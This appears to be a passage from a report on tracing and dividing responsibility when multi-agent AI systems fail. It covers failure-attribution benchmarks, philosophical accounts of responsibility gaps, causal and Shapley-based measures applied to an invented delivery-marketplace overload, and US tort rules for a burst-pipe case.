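Other researchers have tried to improve how the records are read. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, use a model to check handovers between agents. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the correct result, so BLADE also checks whether each agent used its source faithfully. Adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of transcripts where Guo and colleagues tested them.

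EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, works backward from the wrong result. It looks for errors that spread from step to step and for loops in which agents keep acting without making progress. A language model then considers up to four candidate errors and judges which correction would have saved the task. This judgment is an informed guess, because EMFA does not rerun the task.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the failing step. The table compares some of the results on Who&When.

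| Method | Short transcripts: agent | Short transcripts: step | Long transcripts: agent | Long transcripts: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Step accuracy has clearly improved since 2025, but it is too early to rank the methods because the differences rest on so few transcripts. EMFA beat the previous best result on the long transcripts by 3.45 points, a difference of two transcripts. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test on only 28 long transcripts, where each correct answer adds 3.6 points.

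BLADE's average step accuracy, 57.6% across five sets of transcripts, is also higher than it would be in most investigations, because researchers had planted the errors in three of the sets. BLADE found 80.9% of the planted errors in Magentic-One transcripts, but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Planting errors lets researchers know exactly where they are, but it can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues had to remove a leftover planning record that gave away the error in 636 of 811 runs.

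A model's internal activity may contain information about a transcript that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from the internal activity of small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and short transcripts, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Small models may therefore be more useful for tracing failures than their answers suggest, though the classifier must first be trained on transcripts in which people have marked the error.

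Even the better methods identify the wrong agent in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of natural failures. They can help an engineer decide where to look first, but their results would be weak evidence for making someone pay damages.

### When no single agent or step is decisive

In the delivery marketplace, no step is decisive under the definition that Liao and colleagues use, because correcting one request, or even blocking every request from one firm, would not prevent the overload. A method that has to choose a decisive step would still attribute the failure to someone.

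The definition based on inevitability would give an answer, but a poor one. Failure becomes inevitable when the backlog reaches the marketplace's capacity, so the responsible agent would be whichever one happened to send the request that reached that limit, even though the other six had sent just as many requests.

These definitions suit the teams in the benchmarks, where one agent acts at a time on a shared task. They are less suitable for rival firms that act simultaneously. Even in ordinary cases, the convention of choosing the earliest error leaves out later parties that could have prevented the harm.

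### Whether a benchmark can blame the coordination layer

In the benchmarks, a failure can be attributed to an orchestrator if the orchestrator appears in the transcript as an agent. In TraceElephant, experts attributed 18% to 29% of failures to orchestrators or planners, depending on the system. Orchestrator errors are hard to locate. In the Magentic-One transcripts, most of the decisive errors came early, when the orchestrator planned the work and assigned it. The tested method found the right step in only 8% of cases where the error fell in the first third of the run, compared with 52% in the last third.

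In Chen and colleagues' formal definition, the software around the agents includes one function that selects which agent acts next and another that assembles the information that agent receives. Neither function can be named as responsible, because the answer must be one of the agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), lists a misrouted message among the errors that can spread through a team. Even if the routing software caused that error, the benchmark's answer would have to be an agent.

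BLADE and EMFA have the same limitation because both attribute the failure to whoever acted at the chosen step. A missing rule is even harder to detect. If an operator never set a cap, for example, no step in the transcript shows that omission.

Chen and colleagues supply the system's code and a way to rerun it, so researchers could test changes to the shared rules as well as to the agents. *Worse Together* tested a rule change by blocking payment until an agent had read its messages. A benchmark could include "the shared rules" as a possible cause of a failure and use similar reruns to check that answer.

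### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is one correct answer about which step caused a failure. The researchers hired three experts with five to more than ten years' experience in AI. Working separately, the experts marked every step that they thought had contributed to failure in 289 transcripts, and explained what the agent should have done instead.

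All three analysts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked. Two agreed on 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right approach. For example, one analyst might expect the agents to start with a web search, while another would accept writing a program first. A specification that settled the approach in advance would reduce such disagreements.

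The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them. To test a model, In and colleagues run it three times, rank the steps by how often it names them, and score the match between the two rankings from 0 to 1. Steps marked by more experts count for more. Suppose three experts mark step 4 and two of them also mark step 9. A model that names only step 9 would get partial credit on MP-Bench, but none on a benchmark where step 4 is the only correct answer.

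Models look considerably more capable when scored this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on transcripts from hand-designed teams and 0.79 on the shorter ones from automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised scores further. In et al. conclude that earlier results were poor because of the benchmarks rather than a lack of ability in the models.

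That conclusion is too strong. A ranking score with partial credit is not comparable with the percentage of exact answers, and a score of 0.44 still means that many important steps are missing or badly ranked. How much experts disagree also depends on what they are asked. The experts for MP-Bench could mark as many steps as they liked, which left more room to differ. When Chen and colleagues asked experts to name one agent and one step, their independent answers agreed fairly well, at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A sensible investigator would report the errors that most experts agree on, and say which of the others depend on a particular view of how the task should have gone.

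### The provenance proposal

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to use records to identify the responsible parties. Provenance here means a record of how an outcome came about and who controlled each part of the system. They argue that companies should build provenance into their systems before deployment, and that it should let people measure and trace each party's contribution and intervene while the agents are still running.

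The calculation starts with a party's causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if the party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised. If a harm had a 90% chance of occurring, and would have had a 30% chance without a developer's decision, the developer's contribution is 0.6. This contribution counts only if a reasonably informed person in the developer's role should have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility the calculation does not assign to individual parties falls to institutions, such as regulators and standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

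Hu and colleagues store the results in a responsibility tensor, which is a table with three dimensions for the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility. They list eight kinds: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. Each kind has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A party's overall share is the weighted sum of its entries.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that navigates websites. A misdirected search points to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified where to search. A detour to an outside search engine points to the platform operator, who had not restricted navigation. The agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing the parts together. They give no figures for these shares of responsibility, so the numbers below are invented, with all four weights set to 0.25.

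| Party | Standards | Practice | Regulation | Professionalism | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill developer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Platform operator | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Agent developer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| User | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for institutions | | | | | 0.25 |

The shares depend heavily on the weights. If practice has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the skill developer's share rises to 0.42 and the operator's falls to 0.28, although the incident is the same. Hu and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the weights, and they want them recorded openly before deployment. That is better than choosing them once everyone knows who would benefit, but it does not make the result objective.

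The evidence that causal contribution can be measured is also thin. Monitors in the experiments were trained to recognise when a run was likely to fail within a few steps. The misdirected search, for instance, had a risk score of 0.51. Such a warning could give people time to step in, but it does not show that the run would have succeeded without the search, or that the skill developer's decision caused it. Showing that would require rerunning the task with the decision changed.

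In the delivery marketplace, removing any one firm leaves the harm just as likely, so testing the firms one at a time gives each a causal contribution of zero. The operator's missing cap would then account for the whole loss. Other formulas for dividing responsibility consider groups of parties as well as individual ones.

### Cost, privacy and control of the evidence

The records can be simple to collect and cheap to analyze. Chen and colleagues captured full records by placing a small piece of software between the agents and their models, without changing the agents. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's analysis of all 1,228 transcripts cost about $1.90.

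Other parts of the provenance proposal would cost much more. Hu and colleagues want companies to test every combination of components that might operate together. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations of any size. They justify the cost by arguing that a lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than a lack of capability does. Even if they are right, a small firm would pay for its own tests while the whole industry shared the benefit. The long dispute over who should fund the audit trail in share trading suggests that companies will not settle who pays on their own.

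Privacy is a harder objection, because the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. A full record of what agents received would include customers' messages and, in a case like the leaked email in *Agents of Chaos*, another copy of the owner's bank details. But leaving out the inputs makes failures harder to trace, as the fall in step accuracy from 30% to 19% shows. A reasonable compromise is to keep message contents for a short time under restricted access, and to keep agent identities, times and rule versions for longer.

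Firms will also worry about trade secrets, because the other users of a marketplace are often competitors and an agent's instructions may reveal how much its owner will pay or which suppliers the owner prefers. But an investigator can examine these records without showing them to competitors, as researchers did with the confidential trading records of the flash crash. For an overload, the investigator may not need the instructions at first, since request counts and times would be enough to show that seven firms had together exceeded the marketplace's capacity.

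The operator's control of the evidence is the most serious difficulty. Only the marketplace operator can see the total load and its own lost bookings, and records of these might show that it should have set a cap. An operator that can avoid blame by keeping poor records has a reason to do so. Hu and colleagues address part of this problem by judging a party on what it should have known, so that incomplete documentation is no excuse, but their approach does not recover the missing facts.

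Participants can depend less on the operator by keeping their own copies of what they sent and received. If all seven delivery firms did so, an investigator could add up their requests and reconstruct the load of 154 requests a second. This would work only if the firms cooperated and their clocks were synchronized, and it would not show what happened inside the marketplace. An investigator could count on learning that only if the operator had a duty to keep its records and deposit a copy with someone independent. If the records were still missing after a failure, a court or regulator could presume that they would have counted against the operator.

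## Dividing responsibility when everyone contributed

Even if an investigator of the delivery marketplace obtains every log and nobody disputes the facts, the seven firms can still claim that the loss was nobody's fault. Each agent followed its instructions, no firm broke a rule, and the food would still have spoiled if any one firm had stayed out that morning. The operator can add that its software worked as designed. Philosophers have developed this claim in several ways, and the marketplace is a good case for testing their premises.

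### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about government. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he applies it to large organisations in general.

Thompson starts from the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, many people contribute to an outcome in different ways. Most could not have prevented it alone, and many did not know what the others were doing, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. Blaming only the organisation is not much better, because that condemns or excuses all its members regardless of what each one did.

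Thompson thinks people accept these excuses too easily, so he does not conclude that nobody is responsible. If "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, including the "someone else" on whom the excuse relies. Ignorance is no excuse either when it results from negligence. An executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake to be responsible, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, a delivery firm that knew its rivals booked vans at the same hour could hardly excuse itself by saying it never saw their requests.

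Thompson rejects the bad excuses but still finds that the harm can exceed anything the individuals did wrong. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a review of the debate, mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example. Some people were responsible for the crash and its effects, but on leading theories their joint responsibility does not cover all the harm. In the marketplace, somebody at each firm may have left out a line telling the agent to slow down, and seven such oversights seem minor compared with a loss of $700,000. This shortfall matters more for blame than for payment, because a person can owe the full cost of a moment's carelessness without deserving blame in proportion to it.

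### Machines that nobody fully controls

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a different argument, about machines that learn. It has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody normally has that control. The user has it while the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
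3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do.
4. The user often cannot supervise it either, because the machine is too fast or knows more than the user, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. The lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so the responsibility gap will keep growing.

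The last step of Matthias's argument is weak, because a company that sells a lift which learns by trial and error knows the lift will make some errors, even if nobody can predict which ones. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. It is the more useful point when somebody has to bear a loss, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without controlling how it turns out.

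The responsibility gap in the delivery marketplace arises because no firm could predict or control the total rate of requests, not because the agents learned. Each firm could predict that its own agent would send exactly 22 requests a second. The operator could control the total, so a lack of control may excuse the firms but not the operator.

### Responsibility voids

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use game theory to ask when nobody is responsible for an outcome, which they call a responsibility void. *Voids or Fragmentation* gives three conditions for holding someone responsible: the person could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, their conduct was causally relevant, and they had a reasonable way to avoid contributing.

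Their simplest example of a responsibility void is a missed meeting. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend picks a different one. Both contributed to the failure, but neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for it.

Braham and van Hees judge causal relevance by a test from legal theory called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some group of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. The missing cap and the requests of any five delivery firms were enough to overload the marketplace, but the missing cap and the requests of only four would not have been enough. Every firm's requests belong to such a group, so every firm was a cause of the overload.

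| Condition | Each delivery firm | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Met, through the people who run it | Met, through the people who run it |
| Causal relevance | Met, because it completes a group of five | Met, because no group is enough without the missing cap |
| A reasonable way to avoid contributing | Met if it could have booked at a quieter time | Met, because it could have set a cap |

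The firms' responsibility therefore depends on what else they could reasonably have done. In their earlier paper *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees apply the same reasoning to herders who ruin a shared pasture. No herder could have saved the pasture alone, but every herder who contributed and could reasonably have held back is responsible, because holding back would have ended their own part in the damage. Braham and van Hees make an exception for a herder whose family would starve if the cows didn't graze. Similarly, a delivery firm that could easily have waited an hour is responsible, but one with food about to spoil may not be.

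A void could still arise from false beliefs. If every firm had good reason to think that the marketplace limited requests, perhaps because its documentation described a limit, each could justifiably have ignored the risk of an overload. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They once thought such voids too peculiar to worry about, but now accept that this view is less convincing outside committees. In the marketplace, the operator would still be responsible unless it too had good reason to believe something false. A void seems more likely with a protocol that nobody operates.

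They also prove that if no single party can force every possible outcome of a shared decision, the rules cannot guarantee both that somebody is always responsible and that everyone responsible answers for the same features of the outcome. They call responsibility fragmented when people answer for different features. In the marketplace, for example, the firms might answer for the load and the operator for the lack of a limit.

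Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void would let managers escape blame for a disaster. Their theorem guarantees only that a void or fragmentation will occur in some possible sequence of choices, which may be very unlikely, so it does not show that any particular accident was nobody's fault. It also covers trivial features of an outcome as well as important ones.

### Duties on whoever designs or permits the arrangement

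If nobody's conduct on the day seems bad enough to explain the loss, Thompson recommends looking at who designed the arrangement and who could have changed it once its dangers were visible. These people may have had the control that the others lacked. In the marketplace, they are whoever decided to launch without a cap and whoever watched demand grow without adding one.

The same problem can arise again among the designers. Many people may have shaped a system over many years. Some have left, some knew of the defect but had no power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint a person or body to watch for structural defects and recommend changes. After the next failure, everyone would know whose job it had been to prevent it. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands.

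The overseer should be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the people who know a system best usually work for the company that owns it. A marketplace operator's engineer would see the traffic every day but might hesitate to recommend a cap that reduced sales. An outside auditor could speak more freely but would see less of the traffic.

Thompson does not want the study of structures to replace judgments about individuals. He criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to say which officials had failed. One of its chairs later explained that naming people would have "blown the commission apart". Air accident investigators also avoid assigning blame, but courts can consider it separately, as they did after Überlingen.

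Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a simpler rule, the Downstream Principle. Whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it and acting on it, because they could have refused it. Here the rule points to both sides. The operator's marketplace did not have to accept 154 requests a second. The firms received the marketplace's booking service, and Burgess expects those who depend on a service to arrange alternatives in case it fails. Burgess accepts that in a complicated network the answer will more often be a compromise among several parties than a single culprit.

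None of this helps if an agent has no owner and nobody runs the system it uses. For that case, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from maritime law. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a judgment. A court might likewise seize the money that an ownerless agent uses to pay for its servers, though victims would get something only if the agent had money to seize. This remedy isn't needed in the delivery marketplace, where every agent has an owner who can pay.

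### When a group can be responsible

Another reply is that a group can be responsible even when its members are not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have defended this view. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise which options are better, and can choose accordingly. He argues that companies, universities and churches routinely meet all three conditions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, which roughly means that one can reason with them.

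Pettit uses the example of a committee of three workers to show that group responsibility is more than a label for individual responsibility. They must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. Under the committee's rules, they vote separately on three questions and buy the device if a majority says yes to each.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | Personally in favour? |
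|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee buys the device although all three workers oppose it. If their families complain about the lost pay, each worker can say, "I was against it." Pettit concludes that the families can blame only the committee.

Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided contributing to the pay cut by voting no on every question. The workers' responsibility then depends on whether it is reasonable to expect people to vote against their real opinions. If it is not, Pettit is right about this case. If the workers disagreed about their interests rather than about facts, a tactical vote would be easier to justify.

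Each delivery firm fits Pettit's conditions well. A firm can discuss its booking policy, see that a slower agent would be safer, and change the instructions. It cannot avoid responsibility by showing that no employee made a serious mistake. The same is true of the operator.

But the seven firms are not a group of this kind, because they are rivals with no shared way to weigh options or change a policy. If they had formed an association that set booking rules, the association might be responsible for bad rules. Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model for groups of AI agents, because it can hold a company liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. That could work for a team of agents under one orchestrator, but a market of competitors has no comparable central body.

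A court can order an organisation to pay without deciding whether it is a moral agent. Thompson points out that, either way, fines and public condemnation work and individual members bear the consequences. Treating each company as a single party is enough to start dividing the loss.

### Who actually caused the overload

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The missing cap was a but-for cause, but no single delivery firm was. Someone who used only this test would therefore hold the operator alone responsible, even though the firms had sent every request.

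The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that is broader than the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern illustrate it in *Responsibility and Blame* with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is plainly a cause, but it is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

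Under the definition, an event was an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- In some imagined variation of the circumstances, the outcome would have depended on the event. The event must also still produce the outcome in that variation when any of the steps that led from one to the other are set back to what really happened.
- No part of the event is superfluous.

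Suzy's throw passes the test because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only because of her. Billy's throw fails because his rock never actually hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy, but if we keep the fact that his rock never hit it in this imagined case, his throw no longer breaks the bottle.

Each delivery firm passes too. If two of the others had stayed out, five firms would have been sending 110 requests a second, and any one of them could have prevented the overload by withdrawing. But if one firm's agent had started only after the marketplace lost the bookings, that firm would be like Billy, ready to contribute but too late to cause the damage. An investigator would need logs with accurate times to tell the two situations apart.

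### Degrees of responsibility

Being an actual cause is all or nothing, so the definition does not distinguish the operator from the firms. Chockler and Halpern add a number. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for a party to become decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

A party that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

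The operator's choice was decisive without any other change, so *k* is 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. A delivery firm's choice becomes decisive once two other firms stay out, so *k* is 2 and its degree is 1/3.

This measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016). But adding firms can make each one look less responsible even as the overload gets worse. If nine firms had each sent 22 requests a second, four others would have had to stay out before any one became decisive, and each firm's degree of responsibility would have fallen to 1/5. With 100 firms sending at that rate, it would have been 1/96.

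The measure also isn't meant for dividing the loss. The eight degrees add up to 3⅓, not 1. Scaling them down to add up to 1 would give the operator $210,000 of the loss and each firm $70,000, but nothing in the definition justifies the scaling. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that the degree is meant for comparing causes across different situations, not for weighing parties against each other within one.

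Engineers may find the degree more useful before an accident than after it. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component has a degree of 1 if its failure alone changes the outcome. In the marketplace that component is the cap, so a careful designer would want a second safeguard, such as agents that slow down when replies take longer.

### Blame depends on what a party could expect

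The degree of responsibility assumes full knowledge of the facts, which nobody had beforehand. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is a party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability.

In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. After all ten fire, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

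Now take a delivery firm that saw a 10% chance that all seven would send requests at once, and otherwise expected fewer than five. In the first situation its degree of responsibility would be 1/3. In the others there would be no overload, so it would be 0. The calculation is:

blame = 0.10 × 1/3 + 0.90 × 0 ≈ 0.03

With the same expectations, the operator's blame would be 0.10, since its degree of responsibility for an overload is 1. But the operator can see the total load, so it probably had reason to think an overload was more likely. If it should have put the chance at 60%, its blame rises to 0.60.

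A party's blame can therefore depend more on what it should have known than on what it did know. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is zero if judged by what the doctor knew. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked, which would make the blame high. Similarly, a firm that should have expected all seven to book together on nine mornings in ten has a blame of 0.30, nine times as much.

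Hindsight has a similar effect. After the overload, everyone knows that all seven firms were sending, which raises the firm's expected responsibility from 0.03 to 0.33. Legal theories have relied on what a party knew, what it should have known, and what it learned afterwards. Judging a decision by what firms learned afterwards would punish them for bad luck.

Blame has the same flaw as the degree of responsibility when extra firms join in. If the firm had instead seen a 10% chance that exactly five firms, including itself, would send, its blame would be 0.10, because each of the five would be decisive. That is three times as much blame for risking a smaller overload.

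### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total completely. For the overload, the calculation starts with a cap in place and no firm sending requests. The eight parties then act as they really did, one at a time. The operator removes the cap, and each of the seven firms adds its 22 requests a second. In every possible order, one party's step completes the conditions for an overload. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its step does this.

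An overload needs the missing cap and at least five firms, so the operator completes it when it joins sixth, seventh or eighth. All eight places are equally likely, which makes the operator's share 3/8. The firms divide the remaining 5/8 equally because they all did the same thing, and each has a share of 5/56.

| | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3/8 | $262,500 |
| Each of the seven firms | 5/56 | $62,500 |
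| Total | 1 | $700,000 |

Eight parties can join in 40,320 orders, but the firms are identical, so nobody has to check them all. With 20 parties whose conduct differed, there would be more than two quintillion orders, so an investigator would need a computer and probably an approximation.

### Why the methods disagree

The methods disagree because they measure different things, even when everyone accepts the same facts.

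| Method | Operator | Each firm | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A cause | Not a cause | Whether this party alone could have prevented the harm |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | How close this party came to being decisive |
| Degree of blame | 0.10 | 0.03 | How decisive this party could expect to be |
| Shapley value | 3/8 | 5/56 | How often this party is decisive across all orders |

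The blame figures assume that both parties saw a 10% chance of all seven firms sending.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* uses a measure based on the Shapley value and gives an example of how it differs from the degree of responsibility. Three players take part in an event. Players 1 and 3 together are responsible for it, and so are players 2 and 3 together. Each player has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the degree depends only on the size of the smallest responsible group the player belongs to, which is two in every case. The Shapley value takes every group into account, so player 3, who belongs to both, gets a share of 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

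The Shapley value is the better tool for dividing a fixed sum among parties already found liable. It is a poor guide to who should be held liable, because the shares depend on which parties are counted. Suppose that the company that designed the marketplace's software is separate from the operator, and that either could have added the cap. The overload then requires both companies to omit the cap and five firms to send requests. The designer and the operator each get a share of 7/24, or about $204,000. Together they owe about $408,000, compared with $262,500 when one company did both jobs. Each firm's share falls to about $42,000, although the cap was still missing and the firms sent the same number of requests.

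### The choice of normal conduct

Every calculation so far has compared what happened with a baseline in which the operator sets a cap and the firms send nothing. Sending nothing is an odd standard for a firm that needs vans. It would be more natural to compare each firm's 22 requests with a fair share of the marketplace's capacity, such as 14. The firms could also argue that 22 was perfectly normal, and the operator that marketplaces often have no cap. The Shapley shares change enormously:

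| What counts as normal | Operator owes | Each firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| A cap, and firms that send nothing | $262,500 | $62,500 |
| A cap, and firms that send 14 requests a second | $612,500 | $12,500 |
| No cap, and firms that send nothing | $0 | $100,000 |
| A cap, and firms that send 22 requests a second | $700,000 | $0 |

Surprisingly, the fair-share baseline cuts what the firms owe by four-fifths, even though it lets us criticise them for taking more than their share. This is because the load already reaches 106 when one firm sends 22 and the other six send 14. Without a cap, any single firm's excess is therefore enough to cause an overload, so no particular firm matters much, while the missing cap is always necessary. Each firm's degree of responsibility also falls, from 1/3 to 1/7, because all six others would have to cut back to 14 before its own excess became decisive.

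The degree of responsibility these methods assign depends on the baseline. In the story of the broken bottle, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1 if we may imagine Billy's rock missing, and 1/2 if we rule that out because Billy never misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) discusses a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical, since such expectations are known to affect people's judgments about causes.

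Braham and van Hees discuss a case in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but we don't hold her responsible because nobody expected her to. In the marketplace, an internet provider could perhaps have slowed the requests, and a regulator could have required a cap. If we leave them out of the calculation, we assume that neither had a duty to act.

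A contract, a technical standard or the practice of similar marketplaces can show what people had reason to expect, so baselines are not arbitrary. If most comparable marketplaces limit requests, the operator's claim that having no cap was normal is weak. It is fairest to settle the baseline from such evidence before calculating anything, because anyone who sees the four results first will be tempted to choose the baseline that suits them.

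### Why a share of causation is not a debt

Even with an agreed baseline, these numbers do not determine who ought to pay. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives. They note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

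The omission matters in the marketplace too. Suppose one of the seven firms sent its 22 requests a second to keep its rivals from getting vans. Its degree of responsibility would still be 1/3 and its Shapley share $62,500, the same as for a firm that sent them because its food was about to spoil. Most people would want the first firm to pay more, and perhaps the second to pay nothing.

The Shapley calculation also assumes that the eight parties should bear the whole loss. But the owners of the food may have been careless themselves, for example by having no cold storage in case a van was late. They may have accepted the risk in a contract, or an insurer may have agreed to cover it. A party's share doesn't show whether it can pay, or whether making it pay would lead anyone to behave better.

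A court has to decide these matters before it can apply a formula. It might find that the operator and all seven firms were at fault, and then use Shapley shares to divide the damages among them. Or it might find that only the operator had a duty to control the total load, in which case the operator would owe the full $700,000.

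## Liability of the companies that build and use AI agents

A court can divide a loss only among parties that are legally liable for it. When the victim has no contract with them, their liability usually comes from tort law, the law on compensation for civil wrongs.

An invented case helps to compare the rules. In January, a homeowner goes on holiday and asks a home assistant to cut the heating bill. The assistant, an orchestrator, picks a second company's energy-saving agent, which calls a third company's agent to control the boiler. The energy agent sends the instruction "minimum heating", which its own specification defines as the lowest temperature that keeps the pipes from freezing, but the boiler agent's specification defines as off. The pipes freeze and burst, and water does $40,000 of damage to the downstairs neighbour's floors and furniture.

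All three agents worked as specified. The neighbour could sue the assistant company, the energy company, the boiler company or the homeowner, and would have to prove something different under each rule.

| Rule | What the neighbour must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the damage |
| Product liability | The defendant's agent was a product with a defect, and the defect caused the damage |
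| Vicarious liability | Somebody acting for the defendant, and under its control, wrongfully caused the damage in the course of that work |
| Joint and several liability | The defendant is one of several parties liable for the same damage |

The table follows Gabison and Xian's account of US law. Because each state has its own tort law, they rely on the Restatements, which are scholarly summaries that do not bind courts but show what courts usually look for.

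### Negligence

Negligence is probably the neighbour's best claim, because it depends on how carefully the companies behaved, not on whether their agents malfunctioned. Under California's Civil Code, for example, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. A company can be careless in writing a specification that its agent then follows perfectly. The energy company could have sent a temperature instead of the word "minimum". The boiler company could have kept the water above freezing regardless of the instruction received. The assistant company could have tested the two agents together before letting its orchestrator combine them.

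Each company will reply that it could not have foreseen this particular accident. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) regards foreseeability as a serious obstacle, because neither the developer nor the user can predict every step an agent will take. Some scholars answer that a court need only ask whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty of care but points out that it does not determine how to divide the fault. In the heating case, the test seems enough for the neighbour to bring a claim, since two companies using the same word in different senses is a very ordinary risk.

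A company or person can also be negligent in choosing or overseeing an agent. Gabison and Xian give the example of a shop that hires a known heavy drinker to deliver to people's homes. They expect courts to treat a person's choice of the first AI agent under negligent selection, and that agent's choice of further agents under negligent supervision. The law expects more supervision when the danger is greater, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. By that standard, a homeowner who picked a well-reviewed assistant has probably done enough. The assistant company has a weaker defence if its orchestrator could pick any agent on price alone.

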